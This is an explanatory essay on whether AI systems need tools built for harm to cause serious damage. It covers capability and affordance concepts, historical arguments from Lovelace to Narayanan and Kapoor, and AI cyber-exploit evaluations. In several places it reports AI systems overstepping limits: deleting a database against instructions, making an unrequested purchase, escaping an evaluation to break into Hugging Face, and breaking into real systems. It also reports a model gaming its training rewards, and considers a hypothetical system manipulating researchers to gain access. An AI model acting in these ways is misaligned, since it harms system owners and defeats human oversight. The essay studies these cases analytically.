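# Does an AI system need harmful tools built in before it can cause serious damage?

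## What exactly does the objection claim?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that performs tasks such as answering questions, writing computer code or operating a web browser. Researchers, governments and the companies that build these systems have warned that they could do serious damage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider disruption of society. A common objection is that a machine can act only through what its designers supply. On this view, a chatbot has no hands, bank account or weapons, so it can do nothing worse than produce unpleasant text unless somebody connects it to something dangerous or teaches it to do harm.

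People who raise this objection can mean three different things. The weak reading is that an AI system needs some output channel to affect anything, such as a screen that someone reads, a network cable or a motor. The middle reading is that an AI system can use only the access someone chose to give it, so it can't send e-mail unless someone has connected it to a mail server. The strong reading is that an AI system can't cause serious damage without skills or tools made for harm, such as training in how to attack computers or a link to a missile.

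The weak reading is almost trivially true, and hardly anyone who worries about AI would dispute it. The middle reading is a substantive claim about engineering, and it underlies much practical advice. For example, EFF, an American digital-rights group, recommends that nobody give computers the capability to launch devastating weapons. That advice is sensible, but it does not obviously cover other dangers EFF lists, such as systems that breach security measures or manipulate people. The strong reading would settle the matter if it were true, because people could then prevent AI disasters simply by not building harmful things.

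An argument can slip unnoticed from the weak reading to the strong one by using the word "equipped" in two senses. The argument starts from the premises that a program affects the world only through its outputs and that its designers decide where those outputs go. It infers that the program can do only what its designers have equipped it to do, so if it ever does something terrible, they must have equipped it to do something terrible. The premises show that the designers provided the channel through which the program acted, but not that they provided it for the sake of that act, as the conclusion requires. A clerk who defrauds customers by telephone needs a telephone that somebody installed, but nobody concludes that the telephone company makes equipment for fraud.

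The strong reading might still be true, for instance because harmful skills never arise without deliberate training, or because everyday tools are too weak to do much damage. Both are factual claims that need evidence, and the truism about output channels cannot provide it.

### From a written program to an agent

The slide is tempting partly because it fits older software fairly well. In a hand-written program, a programmer writes each instruction. A payroll program calculates tax because someone wrote the code for it, and it does not play chess because nobody wrote code for chess. Such programs have bugs, which by definition nobody intended. Still, an engineer can usually trace what the program does to particular lines, and "the designers put it there" is a fair description of where its abilities come from.

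Developers make today's leading AI models differently, using deep learning. A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. It consists of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, as Bengio and colleagues explain, an algorithm feeds the network large amounts of data and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, to improve performance. The network learns patterns this way, without anyone writing them in. In a model that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, because those features helped to reduce errors. A model that has processed enough nineteenth-century English romantic poetry can recognise new poems in that style and produce more of them.

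Developers choose the data, the training objective and the design of the network, and the system's abilities result from the training. "The designers put it there" is then true only in the sense that they caused the ability. They may not have intended it or even know about it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of sceptical arguments, includes the objection that there is no reason to build dangerous drives into AI systems. That objection concerns motives rather than tools, but it rests on the same assumption that somebody installed everything a system has.

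The weak reading, in its purest form, is that a trained model does very little by itself, and this is correct. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software has to split the user's text into tokens, convert the scores into probabilities, and pick the next token. Without that software, the model does not produce even one sentence.

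Developers turn a model into an AI system by adding standing instructions, stored data it can draw on, and programs that pass its output on. These additions can change what the model can do as well as what it can affect. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper from the research organisation Apollo Research, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues describe a model that has no skill at attacking computers. If someone puts the manual for a piece of attack software in its instructions, the resulting system may have that skill, even though the model's weights are unchanged. A system is an agent when the added software lets it pursue a task over many steps, taking in the result of each action before choosing the next.

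### What happens when a model calls a tool

Agents act through tools. A tool is a function that an AI system can call, such as a web browser, a command line or an e-mail account. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, sets out the procedure in five steps, with a weather service as the example:

1. The developer's application sends the model a question about the weather in Paris, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs that each one accepts.
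2. In place of an answer, the model outputs a short structured text that names the weather tool and gives "Paris" as the location.
3. The application reads this text and runs the weather function, which is ordinary code.
4. The application sends the model the original question, the request and the result, which is 25 degrees.
5. The model outputs a sentence for the user, or else another tool request, and the cycle repeats.

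A model can use the result of one request to make the next. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a user asks about the local weather. The model first requests the user's location, receives "San Francisco", and then requests the weather for that city, though nobody had written a program to connect the two steps.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* contains evidence for both sides. A sceptic can fairly point to its statement that the model "never runs anything on its own". Every action passes through software that someone else wrote, and that software could block the request or hold it until a person approves. The developer also fixes the list of tools in advance.

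But software can run a model's request without a person checking it first. For web searches and some other tools, Anthropic's servers carry out the requests and return the results to the model, possibly several times, before the developer's application receives anything. Tools also vary widely in what they can do. A weather function does one thing, while a command line, one of the standard tools whose format Anthropic publishes, accepts any instruction that the computer and the account allow. OpenAI's examples of tools a developer might supply include an ordinary function that moves money by issuing refunds for lost orders.

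### Affordances, permissions and kinds of capability

Much of the confusion over the objection comes from the word "can". Harding and Sharadin borrow a distinction from the philosophy of abilities. "Jian can hit a home run" states a general ability, whereas "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" concerns a particular occasion. If Jian loses his bat, the first claim is still true but the second is false. Similarly, "This system cannot send e-mail" could mean that the system lacks the skill or that it currently has no mail account.

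Sharkey and colleagues offer more precise terms. They first define an affordance as any resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to an AI system, such as internet access. They then distinguish three kinds of capability.

Absolute capability is what a system could do if it had every possible affordance. A chatbot that is stored on a disk and not running still has the absolute capability to converse. Contextual capability is what the system can do now, with the affordances it has. The stored chatbot has no contextual capabilities, and a system without an internet connection has no contextual capability to browse the web, however good it would be at browsing. Reachable capability is what the system can do now plus what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. Every contextual capability is therefore also reachable, and every reachable capability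 is also absolute.

Permissions are separate from affordances. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, define permissions as the authorisations that determine what a system may do with its affordances. A system might have technical access to a social media site and be able to read posts there but lack permission to publish, or it might have permission to publish but no access to the site. Some permissions are enforced by technical barriers, while others are only instructions. Stix and colleagues cite an AI system that deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code, and a shopping agent, OpenAI's Operator, that made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Both systems were able to take actions they weren't authorised to take. The claim that "it can do only what we allow" therefore holds only where working technical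 barriers enforce the permissions.

Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capability with a simple example. Suppose a model such as GPT-4 (released in 2023) cannot reliably add two six-digit numbers, so six-digit addition is outside its contextual capability. If the system around it includes a web browser, the model can request a page with a calculator, enter the two numbers, receive the sum as text and report it. Six-digit addition was therefore within its reachable capability all along. The arithmetic is dated, but the structure of the example does not depend on how well any particular model adds. Nobody trained the model to do these sums or gave it a calculator. One person supplied a browser for general purposes, and somebody else had put a calculator on the web for reasons unrelated to AI.

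Whether the calculator example contradicts the middle reading depends on what counts as the access that someone chose to give. If they chose to give only the browser, the calculator is a small counterexample, because the system used something nobody had picked out for it. If they chose to give everything a browser leads to, the middle reading holds, but they had no list of what they were handing over. The line between contextual and reachable capability is somewhat blurry for the same reason, since it depends on whether "the web" counts as one affordance or millions. Sharkey and colleagues also describe a harder, hypothetical case in which a dangerous system has only a terminal for exchanging messages with researchers. They argue that, if it is capable enough, it might manipulate those researchers into granting it internet access. Somebody would then have chosen to give it the access, but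 hardly in the sense that makes the middle reading reassuring.

The readings of the objection can now be matched to the kinds of capability they concern.

| Reading | Capability at issue | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Contextual capability, which is empty if a system has no affordances at all | A system that affects the world with no output channel |
| Middle | Reachable capability, which supposedly never exceeds the access people chose to give | A system that obtains access nobody chose to give it |
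| Strong | Absolute capability as regards skills; contextual and reachable capability as regards tools | Serious damage by means of skills and tools that people made for harmless purposes |

The strong reading makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. Harmful skills might emerge in training without anyone intending them, while ordinary tools offer no way to use them, or the reverse. It also matters whether evidence concerns what a system can do in its current setting or its absolute capability. Sharkey and colleagues note that a model training on a fixed body of text can only output predictions about that text, yet its absolute capability may be growing throughout. If a restricted system has done no harm, the restrictions may be the reason, so its record is only weak evidence about its skills.

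Capability is also distinct from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. Many systems can produce text that they normally refuse to produce. The objection concerns what an AI system can do, so answering it does not show how likely the system is to do it.

### How much damage counts as serious

"Serious damage" can mean anything from a large financial loss, through the failure of power supplies or hospitals, to death on a mass scale. Stix and colleagues provide a scale for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They place events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to halt the harm). The deleted database and the unrequested purchase fall in the lowest category, "deviation", which extends up to the level of economic harm at which the United States government treats an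 event as one of national significance. The middle category covers events that cause great damage but that people can eventually contain, such as a disruption that severely slows hospitals and ports. Human extinction is at the top. Of the 12 scenarios in the literature that were concrete enough to plot, eight fell in the middle category and four at the top.

That threshold is high for this question. A loss that ruins a company may have no noticeable effect on the country, but the company's owners would still call it serious. A small unwanted purchase would not count as serious damage by any sensible standard.

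The answer to the objection may well change along this scale. A system that can issue refunds can lose its owner a great deal of money without any further tools. Killing large numbers of people requires physical events, and those may depend on materials, machinery and human cooperation that a refund tool doesn't supply. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that showing AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than showing it could cause extinction. An argument for extinction must also explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail in a population spread across the globe. Someone could therefore consistently reject the strong reading for financial losses or power cuts but accept it for human extinction.

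## Who has made the objection, and what is its strongest form?

The objection is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never completed. Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, published an account of it in French in 1842, and Ada Lovelace translated it into English the following year. In her long *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

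Lovelace's premise is that the Analytical Engine carries out only procedures that people already know how to specify. She inferred that it would discover no mathematical truths of its own, though she allowed that putting formulae into a form the engine could handle would throw new light on them. She was not writing about danger. Her point supports an argument for safety only if a machine must originate something before it can do serious damage. That is doubtful, because a machine can do damage by following a mistaken order exactly.

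The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "Lady Lovelace's Objection". To the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every rule in a program and still not know where a million applications of those rules will lead. Turing also proposed building a simple machine and teaching it, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of its inner workings. He was defending the idea that machines might think, and many surprises are harmless, so his reply removes one reason for confidence that machines are safe but doesn't show that they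 are dangerous.

The argument became one about danger in 1960, when Norbert Wiener set it out in the journal *Science* to reject it. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he described a popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He wrote that people conclude from this that a machine always remains subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy at any time.

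Wiener's first answer concerned learning. The simplest game-playing programs of the time scored each possible move on a weighted list of factors, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. A learning program also went back over past games and adjusted the weights to favour whatever had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer at checkers. The programmer had supplied the factors but not the final weights, and he might not foresee its tactics.

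Wiener's second answer concerned speed and does not depend on originality. People can in principle examine anything a machine does, but they may finish too late to prevent the damage. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The case is invented and the loss falls on one firm, but it directly challenges the strong reading because nobody put anything in the factory to cause harm. Another of his examples, a learning machine that controls the launch of weapons and wins a nominal victory that the nation does not survive, is less useful here because somebody did connect that machine to weapons.

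Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In the extracts reproduced by Today in Science History, he argues that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he says, are the programmer's or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He did not change his mind, and the abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the technology as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He later wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

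Samuel and Wiener could agree about what the checkers program did, and both could be right. Samuel was arguing about where a machine's purposes come from, and Wiener about whether anyone can step in before the damage is done. Samuel also concedes a good deal by allowing for "subsidiary intentions," because such an aim can follow from a programmer's rules without the programmer having thought of it. His premise supports the conclusion that people are the source of whatever a machine does, but not that they foresaw it or can stop it.

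### Software as an extension of its users

Some people still hold a version of Samuel's position, that software only extends human intentions. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, states it fully. It argues that software is a set of instructions from people to machines and that only living things have values, so people must supply a machine's objectives. To act against its program, the group says, a machine would have to be alive in the relevant sense, with physical autonomy, a survival instinct and the ability to program and reproduce itself. At present, it says, machines depend on people for energy, materials and code, and they have an off switch. Dominik Schlienger, a researcher at the University of the Arts Helsinki, likewise says that the computer relates to the brain as the hammer relates to the hand.

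The dependence on people for electricity and hardware supports the middle reading, because people can withhold both. The claim about purposes is mostly about blame. The deployer of a system may be responsible for the damage it does, but that doesn't limit how much damage it can do. The Internet Governance Project compares an autonomous weapon that kills unintended victims to a high-speed train or a car that goes out of control. Engineers build trains to carry passengers, so if the comparison is fair, serious damage does not require means made for harm, and the strong reading is false.

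Some sceptics openly accept this. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in 2026, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. Its two authors, longtime critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe, still hold that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

EFF's advice to keep computers away from launch systems is more practical, because people can refuse to connect them. EFF gives the example of a model that has learned from its data that nations nearly always retaliate when missiles are fired at them. If the model mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, it will retaliate too, unless a person controls the launch. This advice relies only on the middle reading, but EFF also goes beyond withholding the dangerous tool by asking for safeguards to stop generative AI from impersonating the people who give launch orders.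 That request makes sense only if a system without access to the weapons could still reach them by deceiving someone who has it.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker ridicules the idea that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing how it works. He adds that a system brilliant enough to take over would hardly misunderstand elementary instructions. The first point supports the middle reading and adds a prediction that people will grant access carefully. It is weakened by the fact that the people who build a system often don't decide what to connect it to. A company that buys access to a model can connect it to its own accounts and machinery without any of the skill that went into making it. Pinker's second point concerns how a system would interpret its instructions, so it supports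 none of the three readings.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the objection furthest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades while people remain in control. They present this as the median outcome and say they cannot be certain of it.

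Their main step is to replace the idea of intelligence with capability, roughly how well a system can perform tasks, and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and technology. On this view, people should worry about power, which does not automatically rise with capability.

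The opposing view appears in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. MIRI answers the complaint that intelligence is no match for a gun or a rich man by saying that intelligence produced both guns and money. It argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine could break into computer networks, take over machines connected to them and build more. The history of technology doesn't settle the matter, because people needed hands, materials, many generations of experiment and one another's help, as well as thought, to invent their tools.

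Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared sequence in two steps. First, rising capability gives AI systems more and more power. Then that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably go on rising indefinitely. They argue that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and therefore concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make even very powerful systems act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be relied on so heavily, and they think society can stop capable systems from gaining catastrophic power.

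In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, capability here is close to absolute capability, but power could mean either of two things. It could mean only contextual capability, which is what a system can do with its present access, and which people can limit by granting less. Or it could also include reachable capability, which is what the system could do with access it might obtain. Limiting that is harder, because people also have to block every way the system could get more access. The essay's optimism depends on this harder task being manageable.

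"AI as Normal Technology" argues that an organisation would want to see a system perform reliably in minor work before trusting it with major decisions. This is Pinker's argument, but it relies on institutions rather than individual good sense. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole them, the paper argues, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a factory. The paper also argues that organisations are slow to adopt new methods where mistakes have serious consequences. The same researchers had earlier compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction for decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old techniques. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last.

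They also point to controls from other branches of engineering, such as giving each program only the access its task needs, or stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction matters to the argument because a system with no power of its own might otherwise persuade someone to give it some.

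A further reason is that society can block harm with defences outside the AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor, the most careful defenders of human control, rely on this argument and reject the strong reading, because they accept that harmless skills and ordinary tools can serve harmful ends. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker uses a deceptive e-mail to steal someone's password. The attacker may ask a model to scan public profiles and write a personalised message. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the model has no information showing whether the message is for marketing or fraud. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that making a model nobody can misuse is like making a computer nobody can use for bad things, so protection has to come from e-mail filters, secure browsers and trained staff.

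The essay also contains evidence against its own optimism. Developers have missed some failures that look obvious in hindsight. For example, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected users to continue for more than a few turns. The authors reply that such applications were not highly consequential. They concede that social media companies arguably neglected safety in their recommendation algorithms and that regulators were slow to act. They also allow that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, though they regard that concentration of power as the larger problem. They exclude military AI, the setting in which people are most likely to connect AI to weapons.

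### How the argument changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made the argument more conditional. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that many bottlenecks lie between rising capability and its effects, "both good and bad". Yet in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, he and Kapoor point out that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital may take years to introduce an AI system, but a criminal can use one against the hospital at once. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against deliberate misuse. The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

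Their main historical evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools for finding software faults have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and security improved as a result. The authors admit that the transition was painful and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks unless governments invest in protecting them. For biological weapons, they rely on the physical steps that information does not replace: obtaining materials, getting access to specialised equipment and acquiring practical know-how. Governments can guard those steps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

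A harder test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They hold that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. But they reject the view, common among security specialists, that companies need only apply old precautions to a new technology. They consider controlling AI agents an unsolved problem that calls for research, usable tools, changes in how companies are run, and legal liability for what agents do. They remain "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace if people make these investments.

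That proviso changes the objection. In 2025 they could present caution as a normal part of how organisations adopt technology. By late 2026 they described companies with a "move fast and break things" attitude and recommended governance standards to change it. Someone who cites their work to show that AI cannot do serious damage without harmful tools is claiming more than they do.

### The argument in numbered premises

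The best version of the objection combines the stronger parts of these sources. It does not depend on Samuel's claim that machines have no will, or on any claim that developers must deliberately train harmful skills.

1. An AI system affects the world only through its output channels and what those channels lead to. (True by definition, and the same as the weak reading.)
2. Serious damage therefore requires power as well as skill, because skill with no suitable channel changes nothing. (Follows from the definition.)
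3. A system has only the power that people grant it, and cannot obtain much more by its own actions. (Empirical.)
4. Everyday access, such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a conversation with a user, does not give enough power for serious damage, because existing defences block or contain the attempt. (Empirical.)
5. Killing people on a large scale also requires materials, equipment and practical know-how that digital access does not supply and that people can guard. (Empirical.)
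6. People grant more than everyday access only after a system has proved reliable in less critical work, and those trials expose the dangerous systems. (Empirical.)
7. So an AI system will not cause serious damage unless someone knowingly gives dangerous access to a system that has not passed such trials. (Conclusion.)

The conclusion would follow if every premise held without exception. But Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that the premises are usually true, or can be made true with enough investment. Their argument therefore shows that people can make serious damage unlikely, but not that it cannot happen.

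The argument makes no claim about where skills come from, so showing that a model has learned to attack computers is not enough to refute it. This gives up half of the strong reading, but the rest is easier to defend. A critic would have to show that a system can gain access nobody meant to give it, that everyday access is already enough to cause serious damage, or that people grant more access without adequate testing.

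The premise about trials is the most vulnerable to human error because it has to hold for everyone who deploys a capable system. The record of self-driving cars gives the premise some support. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Waymo, which had the reputation for the strongest safety culture, also came out ahead commercially, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Cruise and Uber suffered those penalties after they had put their cars on the road. An industry can learn to be careful from such penalties when each failure is small enough to survive, but they are much less useful if the first failure is a catastrophe.

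## Must a harmful skill be trained in on purpose?

On the strong reading, an AI system can't use a harmful skill, such as attacking a computer network, unless its developers trained it to. The best version of the objection doesn't rely on this claim. Still, the claim would be very useful if it were true, because a developer could keep a model harmless by leaving certain skills out of its training.

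### How training produces skills that nobody listed

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text and computer code. The text includes chemistry lessons, arguments between programmers and reports of security faults, and the model predicts all of it slightly better if its weights capture something about the subject. For instance, keeping track of the values that earlier lines of a program have stored helps the model predict the next line, so it may learn to do this even if no developer thought of it.

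In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, developers set the model tasks and grade the results. In a typical task, the model has to repair a faulty program, and a computer checks whether the repaired version passes a set of tests. The training algorithm makes the steps that led to a high grade more likely in future. The grade covers only the result, so the model can learn any method that reliably works. It may learn to read an error message closely, guess the cause and rerun the program to test the guess, habits that are equally useful for breaking software.

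Grading can also teach habits that the developers don't want. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from tasks that did mention one. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. In the spring it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and, in that time, flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as rewarding cheating or being broken. Writing to an imaginary reviewer is not a dangerous skill, but the episode is good evidence that the people who write the tasks don't know everything the tasks teach.

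A harmful skill may be predictable even if nobody listed it as a training goal. A company that makes a model better at programming can expect it to get better at attacking programs, and can test for that. But this doesn't support the strong reading, which says that developers must aim at a harmful skill to produce it, because they can foresee a side effect without aiming at it.

### Why repair and attack are hard to separate

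A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone make software do something it should not. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of the fault. To repair a vulnerability, a programmer first has to find it, which means reading the code, noticing an assumption that could fail, and running the program to confirm that it does. An attacker finds it the same way. The programmer then writes a fix, while the attacker tries to write an exploit that takes control of the machine.

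Even writing exploits has a defensive use, because a working exploit proves that a suspected fault is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives this as part of the reason Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because it shows them where the fault was and they can exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

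Anthropic's rules reflect the overlap between harmless and harmful uses of the same skills. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, classes finding vulnerabilities as "dual use", meaning that harmless use is frequent but harm is possible. It classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, and places in the prohibited category only activities for which Anthropic expects almost no harmless use, such as building computer worms. Anthropic lets all customers use a later model, Claude Opus 5, to search for faults in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which outsiders usually receive software. The model can do both, so this rule relies on a guess about who is likely to be asking.

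Drug discovery provides an example outside language models. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe an experiment with a program that a small American company had built to design medicines. The program proposed new molecules and scored each one using two predictions: how strongly the molecule would act on a chosen biological target, and how toxic it would be. In simplified form, the ordinary score was

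*score = predicted activity − predicted toxicity*

so the program moved towards molecules that were active but safe. For the experiment, the researchers changed the minus sign to a plus, in effect, and rewarded toxicity as well. In less than six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold they had set.

The researchers made none of these molecules, and turning a predicted poison into a weapon would take much more work. People also chose the harmful goal, so the program did not become dangerous by itself. The experiment is relevant here because the researchers did not have to build a separate ability to recognise poisons. To avoid toxic molecules, a program must be able to predict which molecules are toxic, and anyone who can change its goal can use the same predictions to find them. The researchers wrote that they had not thought about this misuse of their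 work before.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Recent evidence comes from Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but released only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested it. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer with no internet connection. They then gave the model the company's standard software for coding agents and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected faults, and reported any it found. The researchers ran many copies of the model and assigned each a different file so that the copies would not find the same fault hundreds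 of times.

With this simple set-up, the model found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The fault would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The researchers say the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete working exploit by morning.

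The comparison with Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, used faults in the Firefox web browser that Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

According to Anthropic, the Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a faulty web page can do. Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful attempts relied on the same two faults. When the testers removed those faults, the model still did better than earlier models. Across the tests, it could use four distinct faults to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

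Outsiders can check only some of the larger claims, because in April more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. Carlini and colleagues say that, as a partial check, hired security experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

Better evidence came in May from two tests developed by university researchers, one with contributions from Anthropic and other AI companies. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired faults in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control of that part for 21 of them, with the barrier around it switched on. No other model did this with the standard software, although one did so for two faults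 with a company's private set-up. In the second test, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, but ExploitBench's developers verified the results. The skill also works outside tests, since Anthropic has confirmed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems.

### How large and how sudden was the change?

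Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit development, into an index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The improvement in writing exploits therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain.

The evidence on finding faults is weaker. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and a large search with older models might have found many of the same faults. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos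 Preview found one minor fault in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding faults, and Mythos Preview's main advantages may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which faults matter.

A skill can seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, though researchers have disputed how to explain this. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They collected tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, on which performance was no better than chance until the models reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If dangerous skills appeared this way, tests on today's model might give no warning about the next one.

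Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of earning credit is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance rises from about 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model gets steadily better at each digit, but a graph of its fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, many of the sharp jumps became smooth curves.

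The reply did not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their overall error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when smoother scoring was used. The dispute was mostly about how performance changes with a model's size or amount of training, so it is less relevant to current models, which also differ in the graded tasks they have practised. The remaining question is a practical one about forecasting. The dispute never supported the strong reading, because both sides were discussing skills that models had picked up without being taught them separately.

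How exploit development is scored matters, because an attack usually needs several steps to succeed in a row. ExploitBench divides the work into 16 stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the average number of stages reached and the number of complete exploits for four of the company's models: Opus 5, its predecessor Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, and its successor Mythos 5.

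| Model | Average stages reached, out of 16 | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the average number of stages completed less than doubled, while the number of complete exploits rose about fiftyfold. The two measures are not independent, because a complete exploit counts as all 16 stages. Even so, a tester counting only complete exploits would have found almost none from Opus 4.8, although it was already completing about a third of the stages on average.

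### By-product or direct training?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

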